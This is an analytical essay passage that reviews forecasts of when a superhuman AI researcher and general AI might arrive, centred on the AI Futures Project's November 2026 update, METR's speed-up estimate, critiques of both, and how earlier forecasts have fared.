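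In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

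Their main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then estimated the date of the first milestone in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
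| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI has taken over | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability-index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the cases that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

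These methods are not fully independent, because they rely heavily on Anthropic's data or on METR's interpretation of it. If METR overestimated the speed-up, several of the dates are too early. Fitting the full model to a smaller speed-up in May also gives a later date. However, some of the simpler methods leave out any further acceleration, and including it would make their dates earlier. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. It also wants companies to pause or slow their work, and early dates support its argument for doing so.

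The two forecasts give a rough idea of how long the group expects AI's research skill to stay ahead of its general skill. An AI that beats experts at virtually everything also beats them at AI research, so the second milestone cannot come before the first. If a forecaster gives the first a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and the second a 50% chance, then the second also arrives by that date in five-sevenths of the cases where the first does. Even if the first were certain to arrive during 2027, a 35% chance of the second arriving by the end of that year would mean a gap of less than a year in more than a third of cases. The group evidently considers a lead of only months quite likely.

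Even if the first superhuman AI researcher arrives only six months before general AI, it could be much less capable. If automated researchers made progress ten times as fast, those six months would contain five years of progress at the old pace. The first superhuman AI researcher could therefore be a narrow system, five years of ordinary research away from general ability, or it could already be nearly general. A forecast of a short gap is consistent with both, so it doesn't show whether AI research requires general intelligence.

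The short lead also follows largely from an assumption. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the group's model treats the step from the first milestone to the second as just more AI research. People who expect general superintelligence to take much longer usually dispute that step, because they think AI will lack data from other fields. METR's findings are a good reason to move the first date, but they aren't evidence about that step.

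Tadepalli thinks the first date is too early as well. When researchers get faster, a sensible company gives them more chips for experiments, and METR did not rule out that Anthropic had done this. If experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, that alone could make progress about 1.24 times as fast, so less of the speedup would be due to AI.

Tadepalli also questions how much AI helps each researcher. If it made them seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. However, the question compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2, so the estimate leaves out any speed-up GPT-5.2 already provided.

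Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year. But he shares the AI Futures Project's assumption that such a researcher would quickly lead to superintelligence, which is the part of both forecasts with the least evidence. The forecasts differ mainly on how soon AI research will be automated.

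### How earlier forecasts have fared

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a great deal. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* estimates that Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. By November 2020, he gave even odds that AI would pass a point of no return by 2030. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for general AI, but their medians were somewhat later. A forecast's median can fall after its most likely year if the forecast has a long tail of later dates.

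The group then changed direction twice within a year. The AI Futures Project's improved model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), pushed back its median for the full automation of coding by three to five years. By April 2026, coding agents had progressed faster than the group expected, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, less than three months before the sharp revision, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

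Forecasters are right to revise their estimates, but such large swings show how much the dates depend on the latest data and on details of the model. As Mowshowitz points out, a small change in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can greatly change when it reaches a given level. The date in the November forecast could easily move again.

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow, as were those of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. According to Mowshowitz,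 Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed in the late summer of 2025 guessed that AI's time horizon might need five more doublings, at about four months each, to reach 40 hours. That would have been around the spring of 2027, but models were already finishing tasks about a working week long in late 2026.

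This record is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' 8% and to take early dates for automated AI research seriously. It is a much weaker reason to expect general ability soon afterwards, because the forecasts that proved too slow were largely about testable skills such as coding, and forecasts of what a fully automated AI company would produce can't be checked yet.
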